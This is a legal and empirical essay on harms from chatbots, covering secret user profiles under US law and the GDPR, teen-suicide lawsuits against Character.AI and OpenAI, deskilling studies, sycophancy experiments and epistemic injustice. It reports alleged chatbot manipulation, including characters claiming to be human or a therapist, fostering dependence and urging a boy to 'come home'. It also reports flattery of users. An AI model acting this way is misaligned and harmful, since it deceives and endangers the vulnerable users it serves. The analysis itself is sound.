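Suppose a woman uses a budgeting chatbot for six months. From her messages, it infers that she spends impulsively when lonely, gives in to guilt, and is easiest to persuade after midnight. The company stores this profile without telling her, but never shares it or uses it to influence her, and her budget is in good shape. Suppose also that the secret profile breaks the law in both the United States and the EU. In the EU it almost certainly would, because the GDPR requires companies to tell people how they use their data.

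| What happens next | US federal claim for damages | GDPR claim for compensation |
|---|---|---|
| She never finds out | Probably fails | Probably fails, and she has no reason to bring it |
| She finds out and is upset | Uncertain | Probably succeeds if she can prove she was upset |
| The company sells the profile to an advertiser | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds if she can prove damage |

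If a user sued in an American court over a chatbot's profile of her weaknesses, the comparison with defamation would fail because nobody else has seen the profile, and it may also be true. Her best argument would be intrusion, comparing the chatbot to a microphone in her bedroom. The company would reply that she volunteered every message and that drawing conclusions from a conversation is not spying on it. Federal appeals courts have leaned both ways on similar facts. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), one let users sue over face templates the company made from their photographs without consent. After *TransUnion*, the same court held in *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025) that recording a woman's clicks and mouse movements on a pet supply website was too unlike a traditional intrusion. A profile of a user's weaknesses seems considerably closer to a face template than to a record of clicks.

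Under the GDPR, her upset on discovering the profile would count as damage even if it were mild. For the period before she discovered it, she would have to argue that she had already lost control of her data. The German ruling on Facebook supports that argument, but it concerned data that strangers had obtained, whereas this profile stayed with the company. She could discover the profile by requesting a copy of her data, as the GDPR entitles her to do. A regulator could also fine the company whether or not she was upset, so the GDPR protects her better than her small chance of compensation suggests.

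Citron and Solove would class the profile as a lack of control and a failure to inform. It is not yet manipulation, because it has not influenced any of her decisions. The main reason to call it a harm is what the company could do with it next, and a court order to delete the profile addresses that danger more directly than a payment does. The Austrian lawyer got such an order even though the lower courts refused him money. Under *TransUnion*, a court could also grant one, but only if the danger is imminent and substantial, which would be hard to show for a profile the company has never used.

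Aggarwal (2024), a law professor at the University of Miami, suggests regulating harmful uses of data instead of inferences themselves, because restricting inferences can also sacrifice their benefits. The budgeting chatbot, for example, could use the inference that this woman overspends when lonely to sell her a bad loan, or to suggest at midnight that she wait until morning before buying anything. But such a rule depends on someone noticing the harmful uses, and she would find it hard to recognise a message designed around her weaknesses if she did not know that the company had recorded them.

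## Lawsuits over chatbots and users' deaths

A court has much more to compensate in a death than in a secret profile that a company never uses. American families have sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers, mostly alleging manipulation, deception and the encouragement of dependence. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the maker of ChatGPT over the death of their son Adam. Neither case has produced a finding that a chatbot caused a death.

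### What Megan Garcia alleged

In the main court document in Garcia's case, *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided which claims could go ahead. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the facts that follow are Garcia's account.

Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*. One told him it loved him and asked him to ignore the romantic or sexual interests of other women, and some of the conversations were sexual. Within a couple of months he had withdrawn to his bedroom and quit his school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and exchanged a few messages with the character, which asked him to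 "come home". He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

Garcia also complained about the app's design. The characters stuttered, appeared to type, and often insisted that they were real people. At least one claimed to be a licensed therapist. The company rated the app as suitable for children aged 12 and over. Garcia testified to a US Senate subcommittee that the chatbot never told Sewell it was not human or that he should talk to someone who could help (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025).

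### Speech, products and the ruling of May 2025

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes the company's argument that courts had consistently dismissed similar claims against media companies, including claims over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide.

Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protects because games communicate ideas. Conway replied that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model do the same. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory, and she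 did leave the main question open. If a chatbot's words had full constitutional protection, users could rarely sue over a manipulative message, however badly it affected them.

The company also argued that Character.AI was a service rather than a product. The distinction matters because under strict product liability, a manufacturer has to pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

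Manipulation can involve both design choices and expression. Missing age checks and programmed stuttering are design choices. A chatbot's request to stay faithful looks more like expression, but training a model to keep people talking is also a design choice. A user who sued over a companion app's reproachful goodbyes would therefore have a stronger case if they challenged the app's training rather than the wording of its messages.

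| Claim | What Garcia had to allege | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | A defect in the app caused the injury | Went ahead, for the app's design only |
| Negligence | The company created a foreseeable risk that it could control | Went ahead |
| Deceptive trade practices | A deceptive act caused actual damages | Went ahead |
| Unjust enrichment | The company unfairly kept Sewell's fees and data | Went ahead |
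| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Outrageous conduct caused severe distress | Dismissed |

Conway also let Garcia pursue Google, which had allegedly contributed technology to the app and later rehired its founders.

### A settlement, a bankruptcy and more lawsuits

Garcia's case never reached trial. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle it, along with suits from Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI was bankrupt by October. Other courts may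 find Conway's reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, say ChatGPT became his "confidant and therapist", and that OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations, since it already blocks requests for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). They sued OpenAI for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death (*Complaint*, 2025). OpenAI denies responsibility and describes ChatGPT as a service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

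Early in 2026, a California judge grouped *Raine* with about a dozen similar cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that one plaintiffs' lawyer objected. In August, another judge approved the team of lawyers to lead the cases (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). By early December, *Raine* appears not to have reached a trial, verdict or settlement.

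In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general filed their own the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). State consumer laws often let attorneys general seek penalties without proving that a particular person was injured, so the states may be able to challenge manipulation more directly than the families can.

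### The same dependence without a death

A second Florida teenager might have the same conversations as Sewell, quit the same team and become just as attached to a character. When his parents took away his phone, he might be miserable for weeks and then recover. He would have lost most of a school year but have no physical injury, so any legal claims he had would be weak.

The second teenager could sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress, but the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed Garcia's claim partly because such cases typically require offensive physical contact, and everything had happened through a screen. Judge Conway also noted that the company's conduct was directed at Sewell and that Garcia, his mother, was not present. The second teenager could overcome that objection because he was the target, but he could not overcome the one about physical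 contact.

He could sue for negligence, but under Florida's "impact rule", a person suing over distress caused by someone else's carelessness must, with some exceptions, show either a physical impact or a physical injury that the distress caused. Strict product liability would not help much either, because Florida's rule covers "physical harm" to people and property.

The remaining claim is under Florida's law on deceptive trade practices, which excludes claims for personal injury. Damages under that law usually reflect how much less a product was worth than the buyer had reason to expect. A year of Character.AI's premium version cost about $120, so he might recover what he paid for his subscription.

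Florida's wrongful death law, by contrast, allows parents who lose a minor child to recover for their own mental pain and suffering. Garcia could seek compensation for her grief under that law, even though Conway dismissed her separate claim for distress. A parent whose child survives may also suffer severely but cannot recover under this law.

Courts have three main reasons for limiting claims for distress. Distress is easy to invent or exaggerate, while a physical injury provides some corroboration. One careless act can also upset thousands of people, which could make a company's liability far greater than its fault. Finally, judges do not want to supervise the insults, quarrels and broken hearts of ordinary life. Many American states abolished lawsuits over broken engagements in the twentieth century, partly because people had used them for blackmail.

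The worry about invented claims is weaker for chatbots, because the company usually has a record of every message. A judge can read what a character told a teenager, which is rarely possible after a quarrel between people. The worry about the number of claims is stronger, since a single change to a popular chatbot can affect hundreds of millions of users. The comparison with broken hearts is only partly convincing, because a chatbot company earns more the longer the relationship lasts, which is not usually true of a manipulative partner.

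Florida is also stricter than some other states. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a man sue over serious emotional distress without any physical injury, after a doctor wrongly told his wife that she had syphilis and should warn him. Later rulings mostly limited such claims to cases where the defendant owed the plaintiff a direct duty. A chatbot user could plausibly argue that a developer owes them such a duty.

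Paul Hebert brought a similar suit against OpenAI in California in May 2026. He survived, and is suing over psychological harm that he says ChatGPT caused him over several months. Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* reports that he filed the case himself because, he says, every law firm he approached turned it down. Firms turn down clients for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about the law. But lawyers who work for a share of the award have an obvious reason to prefer cases with a death.

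Companies sometimes settle claims that do not involve a death. In June 2026 YouTube settled with a minor who said the platform had damaged his mental health, according to Claims Journal's *Google's YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children* (2026). Snap later settled two such claims during jury selection (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

### Separating the chatbot from other causes

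To prove causation, a plaintiff in one of these lawsuits has to show that a chatbot can cause this kind of injury and that the chatbot did so in the case at hand. The second usually requires showing that the injury would not have happened without the chatbot. When several causes combine, some courts ask whether the chatbot was a substantial factor.

Sewell's therapist, who did not know about Character.AI, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder and blamed social media. Sewell had been using the app for months before the diagnosis, so the app may have caused his illness, the illness may have drawn him to the app, or each may have made the other worse. If the case had gone to trial, experts would probably have compared his medical and school records from before and after April 2023, matched the times of his messages to changes in his behaviour, and examined his other online activity.

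Chat records are very good evidence of what happened and when, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the chatbot, because someone who is already suicidal may talk about it to anything that responds. OpenAI relies on this point in *Raine*. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, the company said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents say the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in them. Both could be true, in which case a jury would have to judge the combined effect.

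A user's prior illness does not defeat a claim. Under the eggshell skull rule, a company cannot escape liability by arguing that a healthier user would have been fine. It generally owes compensation for making an existing condition worse, but not for the condition itself. If a Florida jury cannot separate the two, it may award damages for the whole condition. The eggshell skull rule could matter a great deal to the Californian with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

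A further problem is that courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, except where the defendant had custody of the person, as a hospital does, or could foresee the death. Conway found that the company had no custody of Sewell, but she let the negligence claim go ahead because Garcia had alleged that the company released the app knowing the risks.

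Access to evidence is also a problem. Garcia told the Senate that the company claimed her son's final messages as trade secrets, so she could not read them, even though her lawyers had seen them.

### How many users show signs of crisis

Lawsuits reveal individual cases, but only developers can search all of their users' conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated the share of users who showed certain signs in a given week. The numbers in the last column are those shares of the roughly 800 million weekly users it had at the time.

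| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indications of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures show that even very rare problems involve a lot of people. They are also uncertain, because software has to find the relevant conversations, and small error rates matter when those conversations are rare. If the software wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 ordinary users, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million people in the second row would have been counted by mistake. It would also miss anyone who hid their distress. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the numbers significantly.

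The estimates also do not show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. In a US government survey for 2023, about 5% of adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many in crisis. To estimate harm, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and compare them with similar people who did not use the chatbot. A weekly figure also does not show how many people are affected in a year, because the same users or different ones might appear each week.

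Of the three, attachment is the closest to what Garcia alleged. OpenAI looked for signs that people were attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. But a user can neglect friends for months or miss basketball practice without mentioning it to a chatbot, so the transcripts would not show it.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (June 2025) that 2.9% of conversations were mainly about emotional support or personal advice, and that companionship and roleplay made up less than 0.5%. These figures are shares of conversations, so they cannot be compared with OpenAI's, which are shares of users. Seeking support is also not in itself a sign of dependence. Regulators who wanted comparable figures would have to set common definitions and let outsiders check the counts.

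### Psychological damage under the EU's Product Liability Directive

European law will soon protect users without a physical injury better than Florida law does. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. That settles much of the question Conway had to work through.

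The Directive covers death and personal injury, "including medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to its preamble, psychological damage must be certified by a medical professional, affect the victim's general state of health and potentially require treatment. The preamble refers to the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. The Directive also covers damage to property and the loss of personal data files.

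The second teenager could therefore claim if a doctor diagnosed depression and he could link it to a defect in the app. This is a much higher bar than the York group's, which counts any distress. Requiring a diagnosis addresses the worry about invented claims without demanding a bodily injury, and seems a better compromise than Florida's. But compensation then depends on which conditions doctors have already classified. The current edition of the WHO's list includes gaming disorder but has no specific entry for chatbot dependence. A doctor might use its residual category for other addictive behaviours, or diagnose the anxiety or depression that accompanies the dependence.

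The Directive also helps claimants with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court can presume them. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

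All four of the effects that engineers leave out remain outside the Directive unless they lead to a listed kind of damage.

| Effect | Not covered | Possibly covered |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A false answer costs a saver a $20 bank charge | A false answer about a painkiller leads to poisoning |
| Manipulation | A guilty user stays an hour longer every night | The same user develops diagnosed depression |
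| Epistemic degradation | A student gets worse at spotting weak arguments | The decline forms part of a diagnosed illness |
| Loss of autonomy | A person can no longer answer a partner without an assistant | The person develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder |

The saver gets nothing because the preamble excludes purely economic losses, privacy violations and discrimination as grounds for liability. The poisoned user may also face a dispute. Under the preamble, information is not a product, so a developer could argue that a wrong dose is only information, as it would be in a book. The user could make the stronger argument that the defect is in the software that generated it, but courts have not yet ruled on this.

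The starting date creates another gap. The 1985 rules, which do not mention software, still apply to a chatbot that was on the market before that date, unless the company later modifies it substantially. Lawyers will presumably argue about whether replacing the underlying model counts as a substantial modification.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that could have made other claims easier when they depend on a company's fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that the fault had caused an AI system's output, and order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The proposal let each country define damage, so it might have helped people with claims over discrimination or violations of privacy where national law allows them. It would not have created a right to compensation for lost skills or autonomy. The Commission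 announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. People whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive now have to prove fault and causation under ordinary national rules.

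## Weaker skills and judgment after using AI

Under the EU's new liability rules, a student who gets worse at spotting weak arguments can claim compensation only if a doctor diagnoses an illness. The law has few other ways to recognise such a loss, but researchers can measure it by testing people on a task after they have used AI for it. They have tested doctors who look for bowel growths, teenagers learning mathematics, and people who asked a chatbot about a quarrel. The results are worrying but mixed, and a decline in skill is not always a harm.

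### Doctors working without the AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools analyse the video live and mark anything that looks like a growth. Four Polish clinics installed such a tool in late 2021 for a trial in which it switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

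Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after AI was introduced. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In roughly the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the drop. The researchers suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI's markings and searched less carefully without them.

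The drop may have other explanations. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female doctors but only from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 male doctors, and the men's change could easily be due to chance. Rates fell furthest at the clinics that started with the highest ones, as they would if those clinics' earlier results had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per patient hardly changed.

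A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting decline in doctors' detection of growths after a period with AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period, and counted the patients in whom they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

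| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary, since their unaided work got worse while they were still using AI on other days. Alternatively, the decline may have affected mostly small growths, which the Norwegian measure leaves out. The Norwegian evidence is weakest for less experienced doctors, because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

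An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), describes a third study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed one centre for three years. They found no decline in doctors' unaided work, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. The research team included developers of the AI system. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. This seems true of the evidence on colonoscopy.

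### A comparison that can hide the decline

The Polish figures also show how an ordinary trial could miss a loss of skill. After the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with its help and 22.4% without it. A trial that compared only these two groups would show a gain of 2.9 percentage points from the AI. But the aided rate was 3.1 points lower than the same doctors' rate before the AI arrived, which was 28.4%, though this difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI for this reason.

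Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing doctors who have the tool with doctors who never received it. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) did this in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* by supplying the devices to randomly selected US Veterans Health Administration facilities. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies and found higher detection with AI among doctors of all skill levels. This is good evidence that patients benefit while the tool is available, but it doesn't show what would happen if a clinic lost access to it.

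### Students who practised with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on a randomised trial of AI in mathematics lessons, involving nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked through practice problems and then took an exam on similar problems without any help.

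Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A third group had a tutor version, which had the correct solutions and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. In the table, the scores for the AI groups are the average score of the classes without AI plus the researchers' estimated effects.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
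|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor version | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both tools a great success.

When Bastani and colleagues asked the plain chatbot for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But students did no worse on an exam question when the chatbot tended to make logical errors on the matching practice problem, which suggests they did not learn its mistakes. The message they sent most often was "What is the answer?", and they seem to have copied its answers and missed the practice.

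A survey of the students would not have revealed the harm. Those who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better than they had.

The trial took place at one school, and each exam came right after practice. It shows that students learned less from a session, but it doesn't show whether the gap lasted into the next month or whether they lost skills they already had.

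Chatbots can also help students learn. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) found that students learned more with GPT-4 than without it when it came with guidance from teachers, structured prompts and material that matched the curriculum. The Turkish trial shows the effect of a chatbot's design more clearly, because both versions used the same model in the same school and only the plain version lowered exam scores.

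### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. A 2025 preprint of the same work describes a test with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that the poster behaved badly in all 2,000 cases, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

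To see how this affects people, the researchers asked 800 participants to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person a version that endorsed users' actions or one that did not. Another 804 people read an invented quarrel and a single reply, and answered as if they were the person involved. Everyone then gave ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

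| Effect of the flattering version | Real quarrel | Invented quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.04 points | +2.04 points |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −0.49 points | −1.45 points |

Participants also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering version of the AI more and were more willing to use it again, so training on users' ratings would reward flattery.

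These experiments leave some doubt about whether flattery made people's judgment worse. In the real quarrels, no outsider knew who was right, and a woman who blamed herself for her husband's drinking would have good reason to feel more in the right afterwards. The invented quarrels are better evidence because the forum had already judged the person to be in the wrong, though its voters probably reflect American norms. The researchers also compared the flattering version with a less agreeable one rather than with no conversation, so part of the difference may come from the less agreeable version making people less sure of themselves. They measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether anyone apologised.

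### Losing a belief and losing an ability

A false belief and a lost ability need different remedies. If a chatbot wrongly tells a saver that early withdrawals are free, the bank can correct the mistake in one sentence, but a student who relied on a chatbot instead of practising algebra for a term will still need that practice. The lost ability also affects more beliefs, because people use an ability to form many of them, including beliefs about whether a chatbot's answer is correct.

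In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for doctors. Automation bias happens in the moment, when a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion. Skill reallocation is gradual, as doctors stop practising what a tool does reliably and turn their attention to other tasks. The flattery experiments fit neither description well. They show that a chatbot changed people's view of one quarrel, much as Google DeepMind's persuasion experiments changed opinions about one policy, but not that anyone became worse at judging later quarrels.

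How long a loss lasts is only one part of how bad it is, so a false belief can do more harm than a lost ability. A false belief about a painkiller can kill someone within a day, whereas many people forget how to do long division and never miss it.

The comparative account of harm also needs a baseline here. The Turkish students failed to gain an ability rather than losing one, and mathematical definitions of harm usually try to keep failures to benefit separate from harms. A reasonable reply is that students are entitled to expect a mathematics lesson to teach them mathematics, so the right baseline is what they would have learned from books and notes. An adult who asks a chatbot to solve an equation for a tax form has no such expectation, and it would be odd to say that the chatbot harmed them by not teaching them algebra.

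### Calculators, maps and reliance that people choose

People have long given up skills to machines, often sensibly. A driver who has followed a navigation app for ten years may be unable to cross her own city without it. If she knows this and doesn't mind, the app doesn't seem to have harmed her, at least as long as her phone works. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues make the related point that people sometimes limit their own agency on purpose, for instance by following a recipe.

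Bastani and colleagues argue that chatbots can replace a much wider range of thinking than calculators can, and that they make many more mistakes, so users need the skill to check them. The point about mistakes is weaker now than it was in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says leading systems have since reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. A chatbot that is almost always right about school algebra is more like a calculator, and it also gives students less reason to work out the answer themselves.

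The argument from breadth has held up better. Someone who cannot do long division can still judge whether a loan is a good idea, but if they also leave such judgments to a chatbot, they may be unable to tell whether relying on it was a mistake.

The harm from reliance seems to depend heavily on whether people know what they are giving up and whether they will have the tool when they need it. The driver knows what she is giving up, and she usually has her phone. The Turkish students had to take the exam without the tool, unaware of what they had lost by relying on it. The Polish doctors could not count on the tool because it was switched off on some days of the trial, and nobody had shown that their unaided work might suffer.

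Users' approval of an AI system is weak evidence that they have chosen to rely on it. A person who depends on a chatbot for every decision may be glad of it partly because they have forgotten what deciding for themselves was like. Telling people how their unaided skills have changed, and then asking whether they want to continue, would be more informative. A school could give students a short test without AI every month and show them their scores with and without it. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI and schedule regular practice with the system off. In their view, skill reallocation becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need when the AI fails. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that trials should first establish whether the effect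 is real.

### The patient of a doctor who has lost skill

When a doctor chooses to rely on a tool, the patient bears much of the risk. If the Polish decline were real and lasting, doctors working without AI would find adenomas in 224 of every 1,000 patients instead of 284. Most adenomas never become cancer, so not all of the 60 patients with missed adenomas would develop it. But Dominitz and colleagues note that patients of doctors with lower detection rates are more likely to die of bowel cancer after a colonoscopy.

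A cancer that grows because a doctor missed an adenoma counts as harm even under the engineering definition, because it damages health. The doctor's loss of skill would appear in a risk register only as a cause of that harm.

Even so, analysts could easily overlook this harm, because they normally test a device while it is switched on, and here the injury would occur when it was off. No patient could show that they were one of the 60, since doctors also missed some adenomas before the AI arrived.

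The size of the risk is also uncertain. According to the 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, much of the extra detection from AI is of very small adenomas, and no randomised trial has yet shown that the extra detection reduces bowel cancer or deaths from the disease. If the adenomas that doctors stop noticing are equally small, losing the skill to find them may matter less than one would expect from the raw numbers.

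A chatbot's flattery can also harm people who never used it. If a man decides after talking to a chatbot that he does not owe his sister an apology, she is harmed too. Engineers would not record this harm because it is not an injury, and she may not know that a chatbot was involved.

### When everyone asks the same source

Changes that help individuals can still leave a group worse informed. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently, and each is right more often than not, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter.

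Suppose 11 members of a town committee vote on whether a bridge needs urgent repairs. If each member is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If they all follow the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, each member becomes more accurate, but the committee is right only 80% of the time because its members now all make the same mistakes.

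The example exaggerates the effect, because people who read the same newspapers also share mistakes. A chatbot that was right 95% of the time would improve both the members' own decisions and the committee's. Still, the harm is systemic in the strict sense, because no member has suffered a loss and adding up individual losses would miss it.

Chatbots may also reduce the number of independent sources. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs studied Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. They estimated that activity fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. A quick private answer helps the programmer who asked, but nobody else can read it, correct it or learn from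 it, and later chatbots cannot train on it.

Trust can decline even when nobody is deceived. After the Zurich experiment, Reddit users have some reason to wonder whether software wrote a stranger's account of surviving abuse, and this suspicion hurts the stranger if the account is true.

### Epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker called wrongs of this kind "epistemic injustice" in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. She argued that people can be wronged specifically as knowers, and described two ways this happens.

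In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. One of Fricker's main examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury in Alabama will not believe Tom Robinson, a Black man, despite strong evidence that he is innocent. In hermeneutical injustice, people struggle to understand or explain their own experience because their society lacks the concepts for it. Fricker discusses Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. The term "sexual harassment" was not yet in use. When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, she could give only "personal reasons" for leaving, and the authorities turned her down.

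Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues think language models could make both injustices worse if many people use them and they systematically favour certain perspectives. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, go further and describe four forms:

- Models repeat and amplify prejudices in their training data about whom to believe.
- People deliberately use models to fabricate material that discredits others.
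- Models lack the concepts to interpret some groups' experiences.
- Some people get worse access to knowledge than others, for example because of the language they use.

A widow might tell a chatbot that she still sets a place at the table for her husband, as is customary where she grew up. If the model has learned about grief mostly from American self-help books, it may treat the custom as a symptom. She could begin to doubt something she had understood well. A single such reply from a relative would do little damage, but a popular chatbot could give it to thousands of widows.

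It is less clear that the survivor who came under suspicion on Reddit suffers testimonial injustice. Fricker's central cases involve prejudice about the speaker's identity, and a reader who doubts every anonymous story equally shows no such prejudice. The case would be closer to her account if readers mostly suspected people writing in a second language because their English seemed unnatural.

Fricker treats the insult of being disbelieved as a harm in itself, and practical losses, such as Robinson's conviction, as a further harm. A comparative account can count a conviction or a refused benefit as a harm. To count the insult, it would have to include being taken seriously in a person's wellbeing, much as it would have to include honesty in the case of the contented hotel customer. The draft European standard might cover some cases through the right to non-discrimination, but no obvious right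 protects a widow against a chatbot that misunderstands her.

### Nobody in particular to complain

Epistemic injustice has identifiable victims, but when a whole society knows less, or makes more of the same mistakes, each person's loss is tiny and similar to everyone else's. An American who sued over it would resemble the hypothetical Hawaii resident in *TransUnion*, who has no standing to sue over pollution in Maine. Consumer law does not help either, because users such as the programmer who stopped posting on Stack Overflow were satisfied with the AI product.

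Governments can regulate a harm even when no individual can bring a claim for it. They limit soot in the air, for example, without first finding out whose asthma it caused. They can do this because scientists agree on how to measure soot, in micrograms per cubic metre, and have linked those measurements to disease. Public knowledge has no equivalent unit. A researcher could test how many facts people get right, how much they trust honest sources, how many independent sources they use or how often they make the same mistakes. These measures can move in opposite directions, as they do for the bridge committee, whose members know more but make worse decisions. Choosing a baseline is just as hard, since nobody can observe the same society without chatbots.

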